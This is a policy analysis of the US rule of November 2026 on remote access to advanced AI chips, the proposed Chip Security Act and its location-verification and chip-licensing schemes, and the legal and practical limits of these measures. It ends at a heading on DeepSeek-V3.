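The US government's 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers but would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips under its own name. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

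### How the gap arose

BIS controls the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. It had therefore advised that a company selling computing capacity needed no licence, because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The company kept the chip, and the customer received only results. According to WilmerHale, lawyers often cited this guidance. Shevlane similarly distinguished using a tool from possessing it, but he wanted someone to supervise the use, which BIS left unregulated.

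In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Exporters now needed a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company owned it and the Chinese company only rented time on it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes what followed. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips, though their economies ranked far lower. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China, but data centre owners could also rent chips to Chinese customers and, as far as they knew, break no rule.

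In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on one such arrangement, in which INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. If each chip had the B200's TPP of about 36,000, their total TPP would be about 83 million, equal to that of about 5,200 H100s. The arrangement was legal under the usual understanding of the rules at the time.

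Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible breaches of US export controls, is a more doubtful case. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put the company on its Entity List. Neither this nor the investigation is a finding that Megaspeed broke the law. What the company turns out to have done also matters, because renting a Chinese customer chips that stay in Southeast Asia is different from shipping chips to China.

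BIS had given some warning that it might restrict rentals. In May 2025 it described supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies as a *red flag*, a sign of possible military or weapons use that a seller should investigate. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS also said a foreign company could be placed on the Entity List if it trained a model of military value for such a customer.

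A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 17 November 2023. But it told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports.

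### What needs a licence

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to anyone who sends advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre while knowing that the data centre provides or will provide "significant" computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of processing power. As in the 2023 rule, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese. WilmerHale points out that the control has no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

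The control also covers reselling chips from one foreign country to another and transferring them within a country. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed this exemption here. A server manufacturer in another country therefore cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into its own machines.

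The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval, so it could allow a Chinese company to rent chips that it would not allow the company to buy. That would make some sense, because BIS could make the licence conditional on records of use, and the data centre could disconnect the customer if it broke the conditions. Neither is easy once the chips are in China. However, BIS may not approve many applications, because it wants to "undermine" Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing. It fears that they could train models that help design weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation.

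### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre passes the threshold when it provides 758 of them:

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

If each chip averages 40% of its top speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, which is a reasonable figure for a large training run, then in a year the 758 perform

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

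At $2 per chip-hour, the year's rent would be about $13 million. The result would be much the same with other chips, because TPP already accounts for their different speeds. For example, about 330 B200s would reach the threshold, and they would do roughly as much work as the 758 H100s. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could do up to twice as many operations on the same chips.

A year's output falls just short of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that many. The table shows how long a customer with 757 H100s, one below the US rule's threshold, would need for several training runs.

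| Training run | Operations | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage of Olmo 3's larger model | About 10²⁴ | Six weeks |
| Model at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| GPT-4, on Epoch AI's estimate | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Just over two years |
| Model at the Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10²⁶ | Ten and a half years |

A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing without a licence to train a respectable model, but not one of the largest. The limit is less strict than it looks in the table. If the computing needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, as in estimates cited by Seferis and Fist, then training a model as good as GPT-4 three years after its release would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, which the 757 chips could perform in a month. Fine-tuning a published model on the same chips would take far less time.

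WilmerHale nevertheless calls the threshold "notably low", since the Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders was more than twice as high. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier limit applied to what buyers from outside the D:5 countries could receive each year, whereas the new threshold applies to renting to companies from D:5 countries.

Egan and Heim's proposed threshold counted the total operations in a project, while BIS's counts the capacity available at one time. Capacity is easier to check, because the data centre's operator knows how many chips it is renting out before the work begins, but it is a poorer guide to what the customer can train. Renting 800 H100s for a week costs about $270,000 and exceeds the threshold. Renting 700 for three years does not, although that is enough time for a training run of more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

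### Splitting the chips between sites

BIS counts *linked data centres* together if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the link is only digital, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to find out whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest.

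Renting from unrelated companies would be harder to catch. Suppose a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of five providers whose systems were not connected. It would have 3,500 chips with a combined TPP of about 55 million, more than four times the threshold, but no single provider would exceed 12 million. The developer would struggle to train one large model on all five sites at once, but it could run five separate projects or train a model in stages, one provider after another. If the developer's own software joined the sites, BIS could perhaps argue that they had become linked, but each provider would see only its own part.

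The threshold could also affect customers who pose no danger. According to WilmerHale, BIS adds up the access of all the companies covered by the rule at a data centre. Eight unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a large model. The company renting out the chips would have to apply for a licence or turn away one of the start-ups.

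### Knowing the customer's customers

An exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the rental, so exporters could easily evade the rule if they were allowed not to ask. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The new rule also requires exporters to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence before shipping.

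The checks have to go further than the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a rental can be "for" a Chinese company even if the tenant is from another country. This happens if the tenant trains a model for the Chinese company, takes part in training one or provides one to it.

For example, a dealer in Taiwan might sell servers to a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre rents them to a cloud company in Singapore, which trains a model for a company in Shanghai. The dealer has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre has to ask the cloud company who the model is for, so both rely on getting honest answers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle a data centre to this information. A cloud company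 may also refuse to name its clients for fear that the data centre will approach them directly.

BIS looks at control as well as ownership, which makes the checks harder. A share register may show that a Singapore company has no Chinese parent without showing that a Chinese investor can appoint its directors.

The phrase about providing a model to a Chinese company plainly covers handing over the weights, but it might also cover answering the company's requests through an API, which the Diffusion Rule would have left unrestricted. If it does, a Singapore start-up that sold a translation service to a Chinese retailer could push the company it rents chips from over the threshold. BIS could remove the doubt by stating which kinds of access count.

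### Chips that have already arrived

The November rule tries to give BIS more influence over chips after delivery. If a foreign data centre operator bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved or changed owners. The operator, or whoever else is responsible for the change, must get a licence first, even if the operator played no part in importing the chips.

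According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's permission. The recipient therefore cannot easily claim later that it did not know about the rule. It must also follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

Data centres that were renting this much to D:5 companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 February 2027. They must have received the licence by then, not just applied for it. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

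The threat of losing future supplies should worry a company that plans to replace its chips every few years. It would matter less to a company that could buy from smugglers or that planned to run its existing chips until they wore out.

BIS can also inform individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular goods or customers. This lets it act on intelligence about one data centre without publishing a new rule, but gives the company little warning.

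### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre does not need a licence to rent chips to D:5 companies for *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these systems less of a threat to national security. ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations to users outside China, is an obvious candidate for the exemption.

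Unlike the TPP thresholds, this part of the rule depends on how a chip is used. The definition, as quoted by Holland & Knight, covers AI tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. The suggestions must be based on users' behaviour, past transactions or the features of the items. A system that generates new content does not qualify, so a shop could use the chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, but not to write descriptions of them. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS online.

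Writing this distinction into a rule is much easier than checking whether a tenant obeys it. Recommenders and chatbots are both neural networks, and a company could train either on the same rented chips. A data centre's operator could look for steady traffic from shoppers, as Seferis and Fist suggest for finished chatbots. But a recommender also has to be trained, and its traffic during training could look much like that of any other model. The tenant could also run recommendations during the day and train a chatbot at night. BIS would then have to rely on the tenant's statement, inspections or an informer inside the company.

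The word "exclusively" reduces this risk but also harms honest users. Online shops increasingly combine recommendations with generated text, and a company that added a shopping assistant to the same system would lose the exemption. BIS might have chosen a looser definition if it had a reliable way to check what the chips were doing.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so section 744.24 doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia, but the same rental in Malaysia may need a licence. This distinction is strange if the danger lies in the model the company trains, because the company can download the finished weights from either place.

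For ordinary commercial training, BIS has placed stricter conditions on chips outside the United States than on those inside it, probably because its powers concern exports. The American government can investigate a company in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but the 2024 proposal for customer checks never became final. Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips elsewhere might therefore try to rent them in the United States. American providers could choose to refuse them, and other controls still restrict help with weapons programmes.

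### Whether BIS has the authority

The strongest legal objection comes from BIS's own earlier position. If a cloud company sends nothing to its customers, it is hard to see what BIS is licensing when the company takes on a new one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports and later transfers of goods. According to WilmerHale, the new rule appears to expand that authority to a service that foreign companies provide outside the United States.

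BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have amended the 2018 law to cover remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed new legislation, and doubts whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it.

BIS has a reasonable case that it can apply the rule to new shipments. It has long required licences for otherwise unrestricted goods if the buyer will use them in a missile or a chemical weapon. Making a licence depend on whom a data centre will serve follows the same pattern, because BIS is still controlling the export of a chip. Asking Congress for clearer powers does not prove that BIS had none. The case is weaker for chips that left the United States years ago, because BIS must argue that accepting a Chinese tenant transfers the chip,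 although it had told the industry that supplying computing capacity transferred nothing.

Congress could settle the matter through the defence bill's provisions on foreign data centres, since a clear law would leave a court much less to decide.

### Whether earlier rentals were already illegal

A second dispute is over whether earlier rules already covered some rentals. BIS now maintains that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always did. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's position is that a licence was already required if a D:5 company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre. BIS defines a primary user as one with more than 50% of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

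This older control still applies alongside the new one, and a rental can fall under one but not the other. Suppose a Chinese company rents 4,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large data centre. Its 63 million TPP is far above the new threshold of 12 million, but it is not the primary user because it has only 40% of the computing. If it instead rents 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre, its 6.3 million TPP is well below the threshold, but it has two-thirds of the computing. On BIS's reading, exporting chips for the second arrangement has required a licence since 2023, so a supplier can't assume that a rental below 12 million TPP is exempt.

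The wording partly supports BIS, because "for" a company is broader than "to" a company. If a Chinese company orders a building full of chips and has a Malaysian firm hold the title to them, it would be odd to say the chips were not for the Chinese company. But much of what BIS said in between suggests otherwise. In 2025 it described renting to Chinese companies for training as a warning sign of military use, without suggesting that it already needed a licence in many cases. Its May 2026 guidance allowed genuine operators to continue. BIS also calls the November control a "logical extension" of existing ones, which suggests that at least part of it is new.

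National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules the claim that the prohibition had existed all along, although it describes the claim more broadly than Holland & Knight does. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals "significant but contestable". A company that reports an old rental may receive a lighter penalty, but it also admits to breaking a rule it may never have thought applied. If it does not report the rental and BIS pursues the case, it would need a court to agree that the rule didn't apply.

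### Five more countries and the first reactions

The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however the recipient intends to use the chips. The rental business had grown so quickly in the first four countries. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for certain approved organisations.

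The government can add more countries, and BIS threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system. This gives a country such as Malaysia a reason to watch its data centres. In the week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said operators would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could provide some of the information that exporters now need. Electricity use can show whether a building contains far more chips than its owner admits, but not who is renting them.

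Most published reaction so far has come from law firms, whose clients have to comply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of these controls under the Trump administration. Holland & Knight expects a separate part of the rule to immediately disrupt some Israeli chip designers. That part tightens checks on companies that have advanced chips made in other countries' factories.

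The administration seems to have disagreed about the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the text. WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as evidence that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS may be sympathetic to the comments that companies submit by January.

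The rule's effect on Chinese developers cannot be measured yet. Companies that already rent out chips can still apply for licences before the February deadline, and some of their customers may move to smaller rentals, American data centres or Chinese-made chips. If Malaysia's chip imports fall, the cause could be the rule's effect on the rental business or the new country licences alone. The number of licences BIS grants will better indicate whether it intends to supervise these rentals or end them.

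## Controls built into the chip: the Chip Security Act and location checks

A data centre's owner can disconnect a tenant, but a government that has allowed a chip to be exported has to rely on what the new owner reports. Engineers and legislators have proposed several ways to keep some control after the sale. The chip could prove its location, stop working unless somebody renews its permission, or produce a trustworthy record of its work. Each would give a sold chip one property of a hosted service. So far only location checks are in commercial use, and Congress may soon require them, or a substitute, for exported chips.

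### What the bill requires

The *Chip Security Act* is one of the three chip bills attached to the annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. In June, Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), one of the Act's sponsors, proposed a revised text for the House's defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Eastland reports that the final version, which is still unpublished, differs little from that text.

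Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce must require a *chip security mechanism* for every advanced data-centre chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the Secretary names. Gaming chips, ordinary computer processors and chips inside the United States are exempt.

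The term suggests a device, but the definition is much broader. A mechanism can be any of the following:

1. regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
2. regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them, its subsidiary, or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable;
3. a location check, in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server;
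4. any other method that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary chooses among these options, and the choice can differ by region and company. An American cloud company in Germany might only have to sign a statement, while a new operator in Malaysia might have to run location checks. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said exported chips "should be tagged", but an audit would satisfy this text even if the chips had no tags.

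The text also says that it does not direct the Secretary to require a *kill switch*, which turns a chip off remotely, or *geofencing*, which stops it from working outside a permitted area. It does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip, either. This wording does not forbid such features, but a Secretary who wanted them could not claim that Congress had ordered them.

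| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after the bill becomes law |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days |
| Final regulations, and the requirement itself | One year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years |
| Decision to require stronger mechanisms, if any | Two years after that assessment |

If the bill becomes law in December 2026, exporters might not need a mechanism until December 2027, or a stronger one until December 2030. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, also objects that the audits are merely "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so at least some visits should be unannounced. The Secretary could fix both problems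 in the regulations by requiring unannounced visits and setting earlier deadlines, since the bill's deadlines are only upper limits.

The reporting duties have become weaker. The committee's version required regulations that made companies tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The June text says only that the regulations "may" include this duty. Companies would have a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before having to report it, and the duty could also cover evidence of tampering. The Secretary may keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but does not have to. A smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding to location checks than to transmit a location in Shanghai. BIS will notice the missing response only if it has a list of the chips that should respond and somebody has to report the ones that don't.

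In return for exporters' compliance, the June text requires the Secretary to tell Congress whether BIS could relax its limits on where companies may send chips that have these mechanisms. The Secretary can also waive the requirements if they overburden American companies competing with foreign chipmakers, subject to further conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress.

### How a location check works

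A chip needs a secret key to take part in a location check. The key is a long number stored in a protected part of the hardware. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server measures how long the reply took and confirms that this particular chip signed it. Because the random number is different each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

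Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go to the chip and back, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

A reply within 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km of the server, and a reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

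*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, tests the idea on real internet delays. If a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo and has a server in Osaka check it, the round trip takes about 9.3 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. Tokyo is about 400 km away, but the limit is tight enough to rule out China. Part of North Korea is within that range, although IAPS doubts that a chip there could answer so quickly over the country's poor connections.

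If the company secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip would take about 48.5 milliseconds and the limit on the chip's distance would be 4,848 km. A circle with that radius contains most of China and all of Japan, so the slow reply would show only that the chip could have left Japan. An investigator would have to find out whether it had.

Delay alone cannot show that a chip is far away. In an example from IAPS, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. The formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km for a 356-millisecond delay, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

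This asymmetry also makes the check hard to cheat. An owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look further away, and no reply can arrive faster than a signal can travel. Some radio and laser links are faster than fibre, so a very cautious regulator could calculate the limit from the speed of light in a vacuum instead. The limit for the Tokyo chip would then be about 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail the check. IAPS estimates that this stricter standard might fail more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

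### Servers, keys and chips that never answer

The servers have to be closest together near the borders of restricted countries. A server in Gdańsk, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, would need a chip's reply within about a millisecond to rule that city out. In South America or Australia, a few servers could cover a very large area. IAPS thinks that several dozen would be enough for the whole world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Whoever runs the servers must protect them, because an intruder could falsify the measurements.

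Nvidia's H100 already has the protected hardware for keys, so IAPS expects that a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software, could add the check. The key is the weakest point because someone with physical access to a chip might extract it and let another device answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

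A well-equipped government could probably deceive a location check some of the time, but the risk of discovery may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation's paper *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are less robust than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that the operator of a large data centre would have to falsify the location of thousands of chips.

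A check also cannot locate a chip that nobody has switched on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling usually happens in transit, when a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said in November 2026 that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a Malaysian customer a year earlier. A compulsory check might have revealed within weeks that the servers had never come online in Malaysia, but by then they would already have been in China.

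Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggests combining methods. On-site inspections are effective but expensive, and BIS has a small budget. Video tours are cheaper, but the owner can stage them or fake the footage with AI. Location checks could run continuously, and BIS could use the results to decide where to send inspectors. This seems the best use for them, since they detect only the chips that respond to a server, while an inspector can count the chips in a room.

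### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia opposed compulsory chip tracking in 2025 while developing software that could do much of that tracking. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that December that the company was privately demonstrating an optional program that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The program would work first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features, while Nvidia looked for ways to support older models. Independent researchers had already demonstrated location checks on H100s, and The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* reported that Google used a similar system to track its own chips.

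Nvidia's product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a management tool. Customers install it to see the temperature, power use, workload and location of their chips on one screen. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that the software cannot disable a chip and that customers can inspect its code. Jacobs expected it to do little against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide would not install it.

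On 30 November 2026, after the scandal over Megaspeed, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips and that the companies will use the software to prove their chips' locations in Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse.

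Reports differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs wrote that the data goes to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform, which would let the company spot chips in forbidden countries. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a later TechCrunch report that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. If TechCrunch is right, the software helps honest customers pass an audit, but somebody must still require the audit.

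In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS had earlier made one type of authorisation for foreign data centres depend on proof that the chips were still in the right country, and it named delay-based checks as one acceptable method. That authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since removed.

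### Licences that expire, smaller clusters and secure modules

An *operating licence* would let a manufacturer or regulator shut a chip down, which a location check alone cannot do. The manufacturer or regulator would sign a permit allowing a particular chip to run for a limited time or a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count down the allowance and then stop until its owner obtained another permit. The issuer could refuse to grant one if the chip had failed its location check.

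The longer a licence lasts, the more computing a smuggler could do before the chips stopped. Suppose licences lasted 30 days and smugglers diverted 1,000 H100s just after a renewal. At 40% of their top speed, the chips could perform about 10²⁴ operations before the licence expired, enough for the main training stage of Olmo 3's larger model. Weekly licences would cut this to about a quarter, but an honest data centre would then shut down sooner if the licensing service failed. The chip would also need a counter its owner could not reset and firmware its owner could not replace.

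Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips as a physicist, wants to require such licences. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* reported in 2025 that he planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored, has no such provision, and he now intends to introduce a separate licensing bill in 2027.

A second proposal would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others, and give it a slow connection to everything else. A group of 256 H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about 31 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but could perform 10²⁴ in under four months. It could also run or fine-tune trained models. IAPS also mentions slowing the connections of chips that fail a location check, as a milder penalty than shutting them down.

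BIS found that the slower connections on the A800 and H800 did little to limit training, which gives some reason for doubt. A fixed group would be a much tighter restriction, but developers could weaken it too by learning to train with less communication between chips.

The most ambitious proposal is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, developed by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. It would put a separate security processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-detecting enclosure. The processor would monitor what enters and leaves the chip, check it against rules the parties had agreed on, and *attest* to the result by signing a statement that outsiders could verify. For example, a developer could prove, without revealing its code or data, that a training run had stayed below 10²⁵ operations. The processor could also block work that broke the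 rules. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could later change the rules without replacing the hardware.

FlexHEG comes closest to restoring the oversight a model provider has on its own server, because it would reveal something about how chips are used as well as where they are. Somebody would still have to write the rules, though. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is easy to check, but a ban on training for weapons is not, because an army and a relief agency might train on the same photographs.

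| Proposal | What it would add after a sale | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Evidence that the chip is near a known place | In commercial use, mostly with cooperative owners |
| Operating licence | Power to withdraw the use of the chip | Proposed; needs secure counters and firmware |
| Fixed group of chips | A limit on the size of a training run | Proposed; Nvidia has sold chips with slower connections, but without fixed groups |
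| FlexHEG | Verifiable statements about the work, and power to block it | Research design; needs new hardware and tamper-proof enclosures |

Chips such as the H100 can already attest to their identity and firmware, which is much simpler than attesting to the details of a training run. Persuading rival governments to trust the design could take longer than the engineering, which a source cited by Seferis and Fist estimates at two to four years.

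### Whether location checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster recalled that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review.

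This is one sponsor's memory of a conversation. He said Nvidia never put it in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to confirm it. But it is consistent with Nvidia's behaviour, since Nvidia already had location software and made it compulsory for some customers less than three weeks after the interview. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

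The two sides may have been answering different questions. A chip can sign a message and send it back, but it is uncertain whether the system would work reliably for millions of chips, some held by smugglers. Trade associations wanted proof "at a global deployment scale" before any law took effect. The Action Fund called this a Catch-22 because the associations opposed the deployment that would produce the proof. Nvidia's 100,000 chips are partial evidence, but they show only that the software runs for customers who agreed to install it.

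Even if location checks failed at scale, compliance with the bill would still be possible, because the Secretary could choose audits or signed statements instead. CSET found in September 2026 that location checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In October Nvidia argued that known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That is an objection to the need for the law and has no bearing on whether the technology works.

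### Backdoors and dependence on Washington

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. Citing American AI experts, the regulator claimed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied this, and its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware". He argued that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, because every backdoor is a weakness that an attacker might find (quoted in PC Gamer, *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*).

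American critics of the bill make a similar point. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration promoted for encryption and which gave officials a way to read users' messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

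The comparison with the Clipper chip is much stronger for operating licences than for location checks. The Clipper chip gave officials access to what people said, whereas a location check needs only a signature and a time. The manufacturer can publish the code, as Nvidia has done with Fleet Intelligence, so that customers can see what data is sent out. A licensing system would deliberately include a way to stop the chip. A hacker who took over the licensing service could shut down data centres around the world, and a stolen signing key would let smugglers issue licences to themselves.

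Better engineering could reduce those risks but would not reassure a foreign government that distrusts the United States. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on chips with American operating licences would be exposed to a decision like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Even an ally might prefer a slower chip without such a licence, which would give Chinese manufacturers a selling point. Location checks are less threatening because they leave the chip running, but some customers will not want the US government to have a list of their computing sites.

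### The chips already sold

These measures would do little about chips that Nvidia and its competitors have already sold. The June text applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so an H100 whose owner and use stay the same would not need a mechanism. A change of use might bring it under the law if courts accept BIS's view that taking on large Chinese customers amounts to a transfer. The Secretary could try to verify the location of chips exported earlier, but a smuggler would have no reason to cooperate.

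Firmware updates could add location checks to some older chips if their owners agreed to install them. Operating licences would be harder to add, because an owner could refuse the update and keep using a chip that works without a licence. FlexHEG would require new hardware. The smuggled chips now in China will therefore probably go on working until they break or become too slow to be worth the electricity.

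## Training with fewer or scattered chips: DeepSeek and decentralised runs

Better training code gets more out of each chip without changing the chip's TPP, so the export thresholds don't reflect the improvement. Developers are also learning to train one model on chips in many different places, which makes a large training run harder to spot.

*Effective compute* combines hardware and software in one quantity:

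effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Export controls restrict only physical compute, which is the number of operations the chips perform. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much a developer achieves with each operation, compared with the methods of a baseline year. If new methods are twice as efficient, 500 chips can do what 1,000 did before.

### DeepSeek-V3

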